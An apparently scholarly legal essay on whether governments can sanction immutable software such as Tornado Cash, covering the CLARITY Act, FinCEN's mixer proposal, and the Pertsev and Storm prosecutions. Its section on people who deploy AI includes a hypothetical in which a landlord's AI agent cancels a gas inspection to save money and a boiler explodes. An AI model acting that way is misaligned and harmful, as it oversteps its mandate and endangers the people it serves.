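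The reply to the golem comparison works for Tornado Cash, because the pools are as passive as a shovel, but it doesn't work for every machine that no one controls. Coin Center wrote that a true golem would be a grave matter, "akin to the invention of strong artificial intelligence". An AI agent that finds its own customers and decides whom to pay is closer to the golem than to the shovel. Protecting such an agent from sanctions would require a different argument, which Coin Center didn't offer.

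The constitutional arguments also did badly in court. Pitman rejected the Texas users' First Amendment claim, and they left it out of their appeal. Neither appeals court decided whether the Constitution limits the government's power to list software.

Coin Center had planned to use the Constitution partly as an aid to reading IEEPA, since judges prefer a narrow reading of a law when a broader one would raise constitutional doubts. If Congress amended IEEPA to name ownerless software, judges would have little left to interpret, and anyone who wanted the software left alone would have to win on the constitutional claims alone.

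### A safe harbour for developers

Opponents of the listing have also sought protection from Congress, mainly through the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Emmer, a Minnesota Republican, first introduced in 2018 (Cato Institute, 2026). Its stated purpose is to provide a "safe harbor" from licensing and registration for developers who do not control their users' assets (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Lawmakers then put a version of it into the CLARITY Act, a much larger bill to regulate cryptocurrency markets.

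The July 2026 text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* protects a "non-controlling developer or provider". This is someone who, in the regular course of operations, has neither the legal right nor the "unilateral and independent ability" to move users' assets without anyone else's approval. Such a person doesn't become a money transmitter just by doing any of the following:

- writing or publishing software for a blockchain, or maintaining it;
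- supplying hardware or software that lets customers hold their own assets;
- providing infrastructure that keeps a blockchain service running.

Money transmitters have to register with FinCEN and run programmes against money laundering, and operating an unlicensed money transmitting business is a federal crime. In their *Joint Statement on Inclusion of Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act in CLARITY Act*, the Blockchain Association and other industry groups said the clause builds on FinCEN's 2019 guidance. A statute would be more secure than that guidance, because FinCEN can withdraw its guidance but can't repeal an act of Congress.

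The clause has an exception that would still let prosecutors charge someone who acts with the specific intent to transfer money for another person and knows that the money comes from a crime or will support one. Suspecting that some users are thieves would not be enough.

The developers of Tornado Cash could not move anyone's deposit after 2020, so the clause would probably cover their work on the pools. Relayers are a harder case because, although they don't control the money in the bill's sense, the bill defines a developer or provider largely by the creation and maintenance of software. A court might have to decide whether relaying counts as infrastructure support.

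Even for developers the protection is narrow, because the clause deals with money transmission and does not mention sanctions. OFAC could still list a developer who has no access to users' funds, and prosecutors could still charge him with violating sanctions. Another section of the U.S. Senate text requires cryptocurrency exchanges, brokers and dealers to comply with OFAC's rules. It includes a non-binding "sense of Congress" that nothing in that section limits the country's sanctions laws.

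The clause doesn't change the software's legal status after Willett's ruling. It doesn't settle whether immutable code is property, whether OFAC may list it, or whether Americans may send it money. The bill calls for a study of mixers. Under a separate clause, federal agencies couldn't stop individuals from keeping digital assets in their own wallets for lawful purposes, but that clause preserves the Treasury's enforcement powers and applies to wallets rather than mixers. The developer clause wouldn't help Almeida if OFAC found a lawful way to list Tornado Cash again.

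### Who really controls a protocol

A project can advertise that nobody controls it while its founders keep the power to change everything. The CLARITY Act's test for trading protocols is meant to catch such projects. These protocols are blockchain programs that let several people carry out financial transactions without handing their assets to anyone. Under the July text, a protocol is "non-decentralized" if a person or a group acting together can control it or materially change how it works, if someone can block people from using it, or if it doesn't run solely on transparent rules written into its code in advance.

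The July text used the test to decide who must follow securities rules. A draft that Senate Republicans released on 10 September would also require non-decentralized protocols to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). The commission and the Treasury would write the rules for these protocols. An industry source told The Block that Democrats had asked for this.

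The Tornado Cash pools would count as decentralized, because no one can change them or keep anyone out. The relayer registry is a harder case, because TORN holders can vote to change it, and Willett suggested that such contracts can be owned. But under the July text, a decentralized governance system does not count as a group acting together merely because it operates. If the registry counted as a trading protocol at all, OFAC might be able to block it as property even though it was decentralized enough to avoid registration, because the appeals court and the bill draw the line between controlled and uncontrolled software in different places.

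The test also gives developers a reason to permanently give up the power to shut down a protocol, because keeping it brings legal duties. This is so even if the public would be safer with someone able to stop the protocol. The July text weakens this incentive a little by providing that membership of a security council, a group that responds to hacks and other emergencies, doesn't by itself amount to control.

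### The vote in the Senate

The developer clause was among the most disputed parts of the bill. Bitcoin Magazine reports that more than 60 industry executives told Senate leaders in June 2026 that their support depended on it. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, asked the leaders to keep it, according to The Block's *Sen. Wyden urges Senate leaders to preserve contested blockchain developer protections* (2026). Critics argued that the clause would hinder law enforcement, an objection that Emmer called a "red herring".

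A different dispute did more to hold up the bill in September. Democrats wanted stricter limits on officials who profit from cryptocurrency, above all President Trump, and the revised draft barely changed that part. On 15 September the Senate voted on whether to end debate on a motion to take up the bill. Ending debate required 60 votes, as Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Paul Hastings explain in *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed*. Senators voted 49 in favour and 50 against, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The Senate never took up the bill, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators would accept the developer clause.

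The bill had not passed by mid-November, when Daodu (2026) considered its chances in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*. Its Senate champion, Cynthia Lummis, leaves Congress in January. EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026) gives 3 January 2027 as the deadline for the Senate to advance the current text. Joseph Chalom, who made the forecast, runs the cryptocurrency company Sharplink. If the Senate misses the deadline, supporters of the developer clause will need a new bill in the next Congress.

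## The case for letting governments list the software itself

Congress could instead give OFAC the power that Willett said it lacked. The best-known argument for letting governments act against software like Tornado Cash predates his ruling. Farrell and Schneier (2022) made it in *Tornado Cash Is Not Free Speech. It's a Golem*, two months after OFAC first listed the mixer.

### The golem and the First Amendment

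In most versions of the legend, a clay statue comes to life when someone writes the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. It starts doing terrible things and stops only when a rabbi rubs out one letter, leaving the word for "death". Farrell and Schneier think computer code resembles the word on the forehead because it makes a machine do something, whereas ordinary language changes the world only by affecting people. They add that the developers of Tornado Cash wrote in "indelible ink", because no one can update the pools.

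The comparison was meant to answer critics who relied on the 1996 Bernstein ruling to argue that the sanctions restricted speech. In that ruling, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected the idea that even a little "direct functionality" could cancel the First Amendment's protection of code. Farrell and Schneier think, conversely, that a little expression can't protect a program that is laundering money. OFAC let people copy, discuss and teach the code, so in their view it was restricting what people did with a running program.

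Coin Center replied that the pools, unlike a golem, do nothing until a user prompts them. This weakens the metaphor more than the argument for listing the software. If the user is the one who acts, a ban restrains the user's conduct, and governments often forbid people to use passive objects.

However, a ban on conduct can still violate the First Amendment. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a law against destroying draft cards, which a man had broken by burning his in protest. It said that a rule about conduct that also restricts expression must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict expression no more than is essential to that interest. A ban on using a few named pools would have a reasonable chance of passing this test, but a ban on every privacy tool that a criminal might use would probably fail.

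Farrell and Schneier also oppose banning DAOs or blockchain code in general, and they oppose giving the government a universal right of access to how such programs work. They accept that people have legitimate reasons for wanting financial anonymity, but they think governments have to weigh those reasons against the harm.

### Throwing away the key

Farrell and Schneier also argue that if software like this were beyond regulation, anyone who wanted to help others break the law would have a strong incentive to turn their business into a DAO "and then throw away the key". In a 2014 talk on what he called "allegality", Gavin Wood, one of Ethereum's core developers, said that PayPal employs people who can go to prison if the company provides an illegal service. A program with no operator has no one to imprison, and no court or police force can shut it down.

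They admit that this would be difficult in practice because business rules are hard to turn into code, bugs are expensive, and blockchains have limited computing power. But they expect people to find a way when enough money is at stake.

How much a designer gains by giving up control of his software depends on what he was already liable for. Suppose a programmer knowingly builds a mixer for a gang of thieves. If building it is a crime, he has committed that crime before he gives up control, just as a man who plants a bomb isn't excused because he can't defuse it. The appeals court's ruling would not help him, since it protected only the code. He can escape only the duties that come with running a service, such as checking customers and freezing accounts. Those duties are expensive, so he still has an incentive to give up control, but a weaker one than if doing so made him completely immune.

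Giving up control also has drawbacks for the designer, who can no longer fix a bug or change a fee. The Tornado Cash developers gave up control of the pools, but the relayer registry, which brought in the fees, could still be changed. A designer who wants an income will probably do something similar, and existing law may let OFAC list the part that earns the money.

The incentive is strongest for someone who doesn't need the income and doesn't fear prosecution. A programmer working for the North Korean government is already out of reach, and more personal sanctions would hardly trouble him. If he released an immutable mixer, a US ban could affect only its users, whose deposits help hide his own money. A power to list the software would therefore do something that liability for its maker can't. This case for listing is much narrower than the one Farrell and Schneier describe, but I would give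 it more weight.

Developers may also have innocent reasons for giving up control, so a court shouldn't treat doing so as proof of bad intent. As long as the Tornado Cash developers could rewrite the pools, they could have stolen the deposits, so users had good reason to want them to lose that power. They gave it up two years before the sanctions, although one founder boasted that the design was meant "to be unstoppable".

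Koning has applied the same reasoning to banks. According to Blockworks' *Thursday mailbag*, written the day after a jury convicted Roman Storm on a money transmission charge, Koning argued that banks will move their systems onto immutable smart contracts if no one is liable for money sent through them. Once the whole industry had done so, laundering money for criminals would no longer be a crime. Banks would certainly like to stop spending money on complying with financial crime rules, which may cost them more than $200 billion a year worldwide.

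An ordinary bank probably couldn't do this. A bank has to check its customers whatever database it uses, and it could lose its licence if it didn't. It also needs to reverse mistaken payments and freeze accounts when a court orders it to, which an immutable contract might not allow. A new company with no licence might find the loophole more attractive. But Blockworks suggests fixing the problem with new money transmitter laws, which would apply to people and companies. The incentive argument therefore supports holding makers and operators liable at least as strongly as it supports listing software.

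### Ships, tokens and classes of transactions

A law that let OFAC list software could identify the program and forbid people to do certain things with it, without having to declare the program a person or a piece of property. Similarly, a council can close a dangerous footbridge without first finding out who owns it.

Britain already lists ships themselves under its Russia sanctions regulations. A minister can "specify" a ship by its International Maritime Organization number, which stays the same when the ship changes its name, flag or owner. The minister must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the ship, or is likely to use it, for certain activities that benefit Russia. A specified ship may not enter a British port, and officials can detain it or direct its movements. OFAC lists ships too, but normally as property in which a sanctioned person or company has an interest.

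A blockchain address permanently identifies one program, as a ship's number identifies one ship. But nobody can turn a user away from an immutable pool the way a harbour master can turn away a ship. The closest equivalent to a harbour is the exchange where the user later sells the ether for dollars. Copying a program is also far cheaper than building another tanker.

The European Union has gone further with A7A5, a digital token pegged to the Russian rouble. In October 2025, in its nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, the EU banned transactions in the token throughout its territory. It also sanctioned the token's developer, its Kyrgyz issuer and the operator of a platform where people traded it heavily. The ban on the token applies whoever the seller is, so a German who buys A7A5 from a stranger in Brazil breaks the rule even if neither has any connection with a sanctioned company.

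This is close to what a ban on an ownerless program would look like, but A7A5 is an easier target. It has an issuer, who could respond to pressure. Few Europeans need a rouble token, whereas Tornado Cash had many users with no connection to North Korea.

The nearest American equivalent is section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in 2001. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) explains that the Treasury may find that a "class of transactions" within or involving a foreign jurisdiction is of "primary money laundering concern". It must have reasonable grounds, consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, and consider how far people use such transactions for legitimate business. It can then impose one or more of five special measures. The first four make American financial institutions keep records, collect information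 or file reports. The fifth restricts or prohibits the accounts that foreign banks hold at American ones.

Section 311 avoids the problem that defeated OFAC because it can be applied to transactions, which don't need an owner. But none of its five measures lets the Treasury ban ordinary Americans from using a mixer.

| Measure | What officials name | Does it depend on someone's interest in the thing? | Who mainly has to obey |
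|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking under IEEPA | A person or their property | Yes, a foreign country's or national's | Americans and anyone in the United States |
| UK ship specification | A ship, by its number | No | The ship's master and owner, and British ports |
| EU ban on A7A5 | A token | No | People and companies under EU jurisdiction |
| Section 311 | A class of transactions | No | American financial institutions |

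### FinCEN's attempt to cover all mixing

In October 2023, two months after Pitman upheld the Tornado Cash listing, FinCEN (2023) proposed using section 311 against mixing in general. It had never used the power against a class of transactions before. Cryptocurrency exchanges and other covered institutions would have had to report any transaction that they knew, suspected or had reason to suspect involved mixing with a foreign connection. The reports would have included customer details, but mixing itself would have stayed legal.

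FinCEN examined ten large mixers, which had processed more than $20 billion by August 2022. It traced about 13 percent of the deposits to known illicit activity and 33 percent to sources it considered high-risk. It also cited an outside analysis of mixers in general, which found that the illicit share rose from 10 percent of $11.5 billion in 2021 to 24 percent of $7.8 billion in 2022.

In the second comparison, much of the rise in the illicit share came from other users leaving. Illicit money rose from $1.15 billion to about $1.87 billion, but the remaining money fell from roughly $10.4 billion to $5.9 billion. FinCEN thought the drop in the total was probably due to OFAC's listing of Blender and Tornado Cash. If the remaining money had stayed at its 2021 level, the illicit share would have been about 15 percent rather than 24 percent.

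FinCEN accepted that people also mix money for good reasons, such as privacy under a repressive government, and said it could not fully assess how much of the activity was legitimate. It chose to require reporting partly for that reason. The measures aimed at bank accounts also made little sense for cryptocurrency, which moves outside the banking system. FinCEN considered a narrower rule about North Korea, Hamas and the Islamic State, but rejected it because an exchange usually can't tell who started a transaction.

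The proposed definitions were very broad. A mixer could be any "person, group, service, code, tool, or function" that facilitated mixing, which shows how easily a rule can cover software without specifying its legal status. Mixing included pooling funds, but also using an address only once, exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, or delaying a payment, if doing so obscured where the money came from or went.

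The investment firm a16z crypto objected that the categories in FinCEN's proposal appeared to include ordinary tools such as smart contracts. The Crypto Council for Innovation's *CCI Comment on FinCEN Proposal of Special Measure* (2024) asked FinCEN to limit reporting to services that "indiscriminately" facilitate illicit transactions. According to Blockworks' *Coinbase, Blockchain Association challenge FinCEN’s proposed mixer crackdown*, the Blockchain Association wrote that wanting the privacy bank customers already have is not suspicious.

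Identifying a foreign connection was also a problem. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Should Brace for Virtual Currency Reporting Plan's Impact* notes that payment-tracing software doesn't always distinguish an American exchange's wallets from a foreign one's. The article predicts that institutions would either drop whole groups of lawful customers or report everything that might conceivably count.

In *FinCEN Proposes To Designate Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023), the law firm Skadden expected the proposal to discourage people from using mixers even if FinCEN never made it final. FinCEN left it pending for three years. On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) announced that it was withdrawing the proposal, along with an older one about privately held wallets. It said it had considered the public comments and was acting as part of the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda" and its efforts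 to make digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose".

In its formal notice, FinCEN cited commenters' concern that the definition could discourage legitimate activity, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). It also cited a July 2025 report from a presidential working group, which supported lawful users' ability to transact privately on public blockchains. FinCEN acknowledged that criminals still use mixers to hinder investigations and said it would keep monitoring them.

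These are policy reasons, and the withdrawal does not change section 311, so a later administration could propose a narrower version of the rule. Because FinCEN never issued a final rule, no court has had to decide whether the agency can define a class of transactions this way.

### What Congress would have to write

To restore something like the Tornado Cash listing, Congress would have to add to IEEPA a power that doesn't depend on property. The President could then prohibit Americans from transacting with a listed program, whether or not anyone owned it, but that power would be hard to limit.

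The simplest definition of the software governments could list would be easy to evade. It would copy Willett's reasoning and cover any program that no one can change or keep others out of. A developer could keep some trivial control, such as the ability to adjust a fee slightly, and hand it to an American. The program would then have a controller, so the new listing power wouldn't apply, and the existing power wouldn't apply either unless a foreigner had an interest in the program.

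A better test is whether anyone can refuse service to a sanctioned user. If an American can, OFAC can already require that person to do so. If nobody can, the program is eligible for listing, even if someone has kept minor powers over it. The drawback is that OFAC and the courts would have to settle technical disputes about who holds which powers, and developers could change the arrangement after each decision.

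Congress would also have to decide whether a listing covers one address or every copy of the code. Listing addresses is more precise, but OFAC would have to list each new copy separately. Listing all copies would cover programs with no criminal users and make the First Amendment problem worse. Either way, the amended statute should protect publishing, studying and teaching the code, as OFAC's guidance did in 2022.

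IEEPA currently ties a target to a foreign threat by requiring that a foreigner have an interest in the property. Without that requirement, the amendment would need another link to a foreign threat, such as substantial use of the program by people already under sanctions. It would also have to set a threshold for "substantial", because sanctioned people use email and dollar bills too.

A fixed percentage threshold would work badly. The mixer figures show that when other users leave, the illicit share rises even if criminals send no more money than before. A listing that drives those users away could therefore produce the evidence for keeping it in force. An enemy could also push a program over the threshold by sending stolen money through it. It would be safer to require OFAC to show both a large amount and a large share of illicit money, and to explain why action against people wouldn't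 be enough. This would slow listings, and OFAC would still want to keep some of its evidence secret.

OFAC should have to prove the foreign connection when it lists the program, rather than leave users to work it out for each payment. FinCEN had already concluded that exchanges usually can't identify North Korean money when it arrives, and individuals have even less information.

Since an ownerless program can't petition for its own removal from the sanctions list, the amendment could give the right to petition to any American who had used the program before it was listed or could show a concrete reason to use it. OFAC would then have more petitions to answer, including some from people acting for criminals.

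Even with that right, users might not bother to petition once they had moved to another service, so Congress could make each listing expire after a year or two unless OFAC renewed it with fresh evidence. A renewal requirement without new evidence would achieve little, because presidents routinely continue national emergencies that would otherwise lapse after a year.

The amendment could keep users' money from being trapped by requiring OFAC to issue a general licence on the day it lists the software. The licence would let users withdraw earlier deposits without applying one by one. To stop thieves from using the licence, OFAC could require people to withdraw to an account in their own name at a regulated exchange and keep proof of the original deposit.

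Users would then recover their money but lose the privacy they had used the mixer for. Someone who had used it to keep a hostile government from learning about a donation might reasonably hesitate to give an exchange a record of it. The licence would also have to cover the relayer's fee.

The amendment could specify that merely receiving an unsolicited payment is not a violation, so that recipients would no longer depend on OFAC's enforcement priorities.

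Criminals would claim that they hadn't asked for their payments either. Congress could limit the protection to people who neither requested the money nor knew it was coming, and require a report for amounts above some threshold. OFAC would then have to prove in the larger cases that the recipient knew about the payment, which is harder than proving that a transfer happened.

No prominent bill in Congress would make these changes. The July text of the CLARITY Act gives OFAC no new power to list software. The Blockchain Integrity Act, which Representative Sean Casten introduced in 2024, would have come closer by barring financial institutions for two years from accepting funds that had passed through a mixer. But like FinCEN's proposal, it relied on companies that can obey an order, and it would have left IEEPA's property requirement in place.

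## The case for holding makers, operators and users responsible

Congress may not need to give OFAC any power over ownerless software if the law can already hold its makers, operators and users responsible. Someone wrote and launched the program, other people may earn fees by serving its users, and the users decide when to run it. If all these people must answer for what they do, the program, like any other tool, needs no legal status of its own.

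Prosecutors in two countries have tried this approach against the founders of Tornado Cash. They had to explain how the founders could be guilty of what the program did after the founders gave up the power to stop it.

### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

The Dutch District Court of Oost-Brabant (2024) gave the first judgment on 14 May, convicting Alexey Pertsev of habitual money laundering. Pertsev had founded Tornado Cash with Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. The charge covered 535,809 ether from 36 hacks, worth about $1.2 billion. The court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

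Pertsev said that he had built a privacy tool for honest people and that users were responsible for any abuse. His lawyers added that he had no influence over the autonomous contracts.

The court first asked who had hidden the money, and refused to treat Tornado Cash as merely a tool in the thief's hands. When a thief puts stolen ether into a pool and takes it out at a new address, the program, rather than the thief, breaks the trail. It didn't matter that the founders never held anyone's ether, because Dutch law requires some possession of the money for certain kinds of laundering, such as transferring or converting it, but not for hiding its origin.

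The court then attributed the program's work to the three founders, who had designed it, launched it and kept developing it. They had chosen to make the contracts autonomous and unchangeable, so they could not use those features as an excuse. If Pertsev had wanted a way to act against abuse, he should have built one in, according to the Dutch judiciary's English summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*.

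The founders had handed Tornado Cash to a DAO in December 2020, but this did not help Pertsev either. The DAO's votes could not change the pools, so the handover could not shift responsibility for them. The court also doubted that the founders had given up control. They and two investors received 30 percent of the 10 million TORN tokens, while a major proposal needed only 25,000 votes to pass. The team kept some proposals off its public channels and sometimes changed the software without asking the community.

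Judith de Boer, who represents Pertsev on appeal, objects that the court treated the code as the criminal and then punished a man for writing it. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) reports her argument that nobody storms a car maker's office when a robber uses one of its cars to get away. Her first objection has some basis, because the court wrote that different people or instruments can be guilty of laundering the same money, and an instrument can't be guilty of anything. But the conviction doesn't depend on that wording, because the court could have said that Pertsev himself hid the money, using the code as his tool.

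The comparison with cars is better, and Coin Center's *Expert opinion to the Court of Appeal in the Netherlands*, written with the DeFi Education Fund, also relies on it. The two groups warn that the court's theory would require developers to foresee every misuse of a product when they create it, and to shut it down the first time a criminal misuses it. They give the example of an email provider that keeps paying for its servers after learning that a customer has used his account to sell stolen goods.

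It would be absurd to hold a car maker liable just because some robbers drive its cars, but Pertsev's case was more extreme. The court estimated that almost 30 percent of all the ether deposited in Tornado Cash came from hacks, and the product's whole purpose was to make funds hard to trace. The case against a car maker would be stronger too if robbers drove nearly a third of its cars and it kept improving the features they liked.

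### What Pertsev knew and when

Money laundering under Dutch law requires intent, but *conditional intent* is enough. The prosecution had to show that Pertsev knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the ether came from crime.

The strongest evidence concerned the Lazarus Group's theft from the game Axie Infinity. The founders discussed the hack in a chat on 29 March 2022. Between 5 April and 19 May, almost $450 million of the stolen ether went through Tornado Cash. On 15 April the team announced that its website would check for sanctioned addresses, but Pertsev admitted he knew this couldn't keep hackers out. A hacker only had to move the money to another address first. When theft victims asked for help, the founders sent a standard reply that they could do nothing.

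Pertsev also pointed to a compliance tool from June 2020, which let users prove where their money came from. The court gave this little weight because using the tool was voluntary and a thief would not use it. Legal advice that Tornado Cash fell outside FinCEN's rules didn't help him either, because a person with no duty to check his customers still may not launder their money.

Most of this evidence dates from long after May 2020, when the founders gave up control of the pools. Pertsev went on improving the relayer software and other parts until police arrested him in August 2022, and he held tokens that could gain value from other people's use of the mixer. A programmer who had left in May 2020 would have been much harder to convict. The prosecution would have had to rely on the court's view that criminal use was foreseeable from the start, a view based partly on a 2014 warning about mixers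 from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. General knowledge that criminals use mixers is much weaker evidence than a chat about a particular theft. *Tornado Cash* (2024), by the Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten, also asks how specific a developer's knowledge must be and how it must relate to what he did.

De Boer asks whether a developer should be responsible "in eternity" for code that he cannot change, given that people went on using the pools while Pertsev was in prison. The charge covered only the period up to the day of his arrest, so the court didn't have to answer this question. It would be reasonable to hold him liable for what he built, promoted and improved while he knew about the thefts, but not for a deposit that a stranger makes twenty years later. The court didn't make this distinction when it said that the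 founders are fully responsible for how Tornado Cash works.

*Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (The Block, 2024) reported that Pertsev appealed within two days. He left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his case. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) describes a preparatory hearing, based on one attendee's recollections. The defence disputed whether the prosecution had proved the underlying thefts and asked to inspect the software used to trace the ether, because sums on the public ledger didn't match the government's figures. It also challenged the evidence that most users came through the website, which was based on 123 records from one relayer in one week.

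The website evidence matters because the founders could change the website. If thieves went straight to the pools, the founders could have done little to stop the laundering by changing the website. The district court's main reasoning would still hold even then, because the court treated the design of the pools themselves as the founders' responsibility. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not announced a hearing date, and the moderator of a panel with de Boer hoped for a hearing in 2027.

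### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged Storm in August 2023 with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted him of the unlicensed business charge but deadlocked on the other two, according to Venable's *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment* (2025). The conviction carries up to five years in prison, while each of the other counts carries up to twenty. The government may try him again on those two counts because the jury did not acquit him of them.

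The sanctions charge shows why Willett's ruling helps developers so little. Prosecutors alleged that the founders had agreed to keep providing services to the Lazarus Group, which OFAC had listed. The jury couldn't agree on whether Storm was guilty of this charge. Sanctions law forbids providing services to a listed person, so the charge didn't depend on whether the pools were anyone's property.

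The main dispute on the count that produced a conviction was about custody. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) notes that Tornado Cash never directly took custody of users' funds. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center argued that people can't transfer money they don't possess or control, as Blockworks' *Tornado Cash developer conviction raises alarm for open-source devs* reports. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, had already rejected that reading in 2024, when she refused to dismiss the charges and held that the money transmission statute doesn't require control of the funds.

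Blockworks also complains that the government ignored FinCEN's 2019 guidance, which exempts people who only supply software. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register with FinCEN before the trial began. They kept a separate part of the statute that covers transmitting money the defendant knows to be criminal, so the case depended more on what Storm knew and less on whether he had registered.

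The verdict doesn't show that the jurors regarded deploying immutable smart contracts as money transmission, although Blockworks says they did. Prosecutors presented the pools, the website and the relayers as one business. Jurors don't give reasons, so they may have convicted Storm for the parts he still ran.

Storm has asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. His lawyers argue that the government proved at most that he failed to stop criminals, when it had to prove that he meant to help them. The motion is pending, and the retrial on the two deadlocked counts is set for April 2027. Shortly after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, who then ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Under that position, prosecutors could still charge anyone whose intent is in doubt, and a later administration could take a different view.

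Operators who hold their customers' money are much easier to convict. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, an early mixer whose users sent their bitcoin to addresses he controlled. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found enough reliable evidence to tie him to the service and enough of a connection to Washington to try him there. In Storm's case, by contrast, everyone knows who built the software, and the lawyers argue over whether building and maintaining it was a crime.

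### Robots as underlings

Koning thinks the difference between Sterlingov and Pertsev should not decide who goes to prison. In Moneyness' *I didn't launder the cash, your honor. The robot did* (2024), he supports Pertsev's conviction, although he thinks the sentence was too long. He sees the pools as code versions of the underlings that gang leaders have always put between themselves and dirty money. If the law let people blame autonomous code, Sterlingov could leave prison, rebuild his mixer with immutable contracts and run it legally, and a courier could use the same excuse after sending drug money over the Mexican border by autonomous drone.

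His historical example is Jonathan Wild, who dominated London's trade in stolen goods in the 1710s. England had made it a crime in 1692 to knowingly receive stolen property, so Wild never touched any. He had thieves tell him what they had taken, then found the victims and arranged for a porter to return the goods for a reward. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to take such a reward without prosecuting the thief, and Wild was hanged under that law in 1725.

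The example supports Koning's view that criminals adapt to the law, but it fits poorly with his defence of the verdict. Parliament dealt with Wild by passing a new act that described what he did, whereas the Dutch court applied an existing law to a new kind of machine. De Boer could accept everything Koning says about Wild and still argue that developers deserve a clear statute before anyone sends them to prison. However, Dutch law already covered hiding the origin of money without possessing it, so the court had a smaller gap in the law to fill than the judges of 1717.

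A reader named Bruno objected in the comments that the same reasoning would make criminals of people who write encryption or password-cracking software. Koning replied that the law has long treated financial products differently, and that Pertsev had helped build a financial institution. This reply narrows the principle so much that it might not cover the maker of a robot assassin, although ordinary murder laws would.

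Bruno then asked about a programmer who only posts the code on GitHub and lets someone else launch it. Koning conceded that this was much more complicated and that the charge would probably fall on whoever launched the code, unless the author was working with that person or collecting royalties. This is a sensible answer, but would-be launderers could exploit it by having the author publish under his own name, take no money, and leave the launch to an anonymous stranger.

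### People who deploy AI

A smart contract follows fixed instructions, so its maker can know what it will do, but the maker of an AI agent often can't predict what the agent will do. A company could therefore say that its agent caused harm by making its own decision, which nobody at the company had asked for.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to arrange repairs, and the agent cancels a gas inspection to save money. If the boiler explodes, the landlord can't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

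AB 316 creates no new liability, so the tenant still has to prove her case, for instance that the landlord was careless and that his carelessness caused the explosion. He may still argue that something else caused it, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people share the blame.

The defence of foreseeability could let defendants revive part of the barred argument. A defendant who cannot argue that "the agent did it by itself" can still argue that "no reasonable person could have expected the agent to do that", and a good lawyer will turn the first argument into the second. The statute still helps the tenant, since the landlord now has to show what he knew about the agent and what checks he made. If the agent had cancelled two inspections the month before, he would struggle to show that its behaviour was unforeseeable.

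AB 316 would probably not apply to Tornado Cash. The act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, and Tornado Cash's pools only check a key and release a fixed sum. The act also does not address federal sanctions or criminal charges, and it does not help a victim who can't find a defendant.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, offer a more general theory in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI programs, in their view, have no intentions. If a business could avoid those rules by replacing an employee with a program, it would have a strong reason to do so. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the program's conduct by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind it to those standards. Courts could ask whether the conduct met a reasonable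 level of care, or treat the actor as having intended the foreseeable results of its conduct. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

If a chatbot defames a real person by inventing a criminal record, for example, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable precautions against such inventions when it designed the system, and whether it responded properly once it learned of the problem. Looking for the chatbot's state of mind does not help the victim, because the chatbot feels no malice and does not know that the story is false.

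Under this theory, a court judging a mixer would ask whether a careful developer could have protected honest users' privacy while doing more to keep thieves out, rather than what Pertsev intended. That question works well in a civil case brought by the victims of a hack, but less well in deciding who goes to prison, because criminal law usually punishes people for more than falling below a reasonable standard. Objective standards are also little help with an agent that no one owns or controls, since Ayres and Balkin rely on a person or company to bear the consequences.

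### Fining users and threatening relayers

After Willett's ruling, Koning suggested in Moneyness that OFAC could leave the Tornado Cash contracts alone and penalise the people who use them. Because every deposit enlarges the pool in which the Lazarus Group hides its money, he thinks depositors provide North Korea with a prohibited financial service, even if their own money is clean. He would include people who deposited at the same time as Lazarus and those who kept depositing after its use of the pools became public knowledge.

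Koning described an option in which OFAC would begin with a public warning. Foreigners who kept mixing their money with North Korea's after that could be put on the sanctions list, and Americans who did so would face civil fines. Koning thought a $10,000 fine would discourage most use. OFAC would threaten relayers in the same way. He didn't say that OFAC should adopt this option.

The legal theory is weak when applied to any single user. In a pool of 1,000 deposits, one more deposit lowers an observer's chance of a correct blind guess from 0.1 percent to about 0.0999 percent. The depositor has given Lazarus almost nothing, never chose to deal with it and can't exclude it. A court might well hesitate to call this a service. Koning's argument is much stronger for the depositors as a group, because without them Lazarus would have nobody to hide among.

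The proposal would also hurt the same honest users that a listing did. Warning every depositor that they risk a fine is, in practice, close to banning the pools, and a judge might see it as a way around Willett's ruling.

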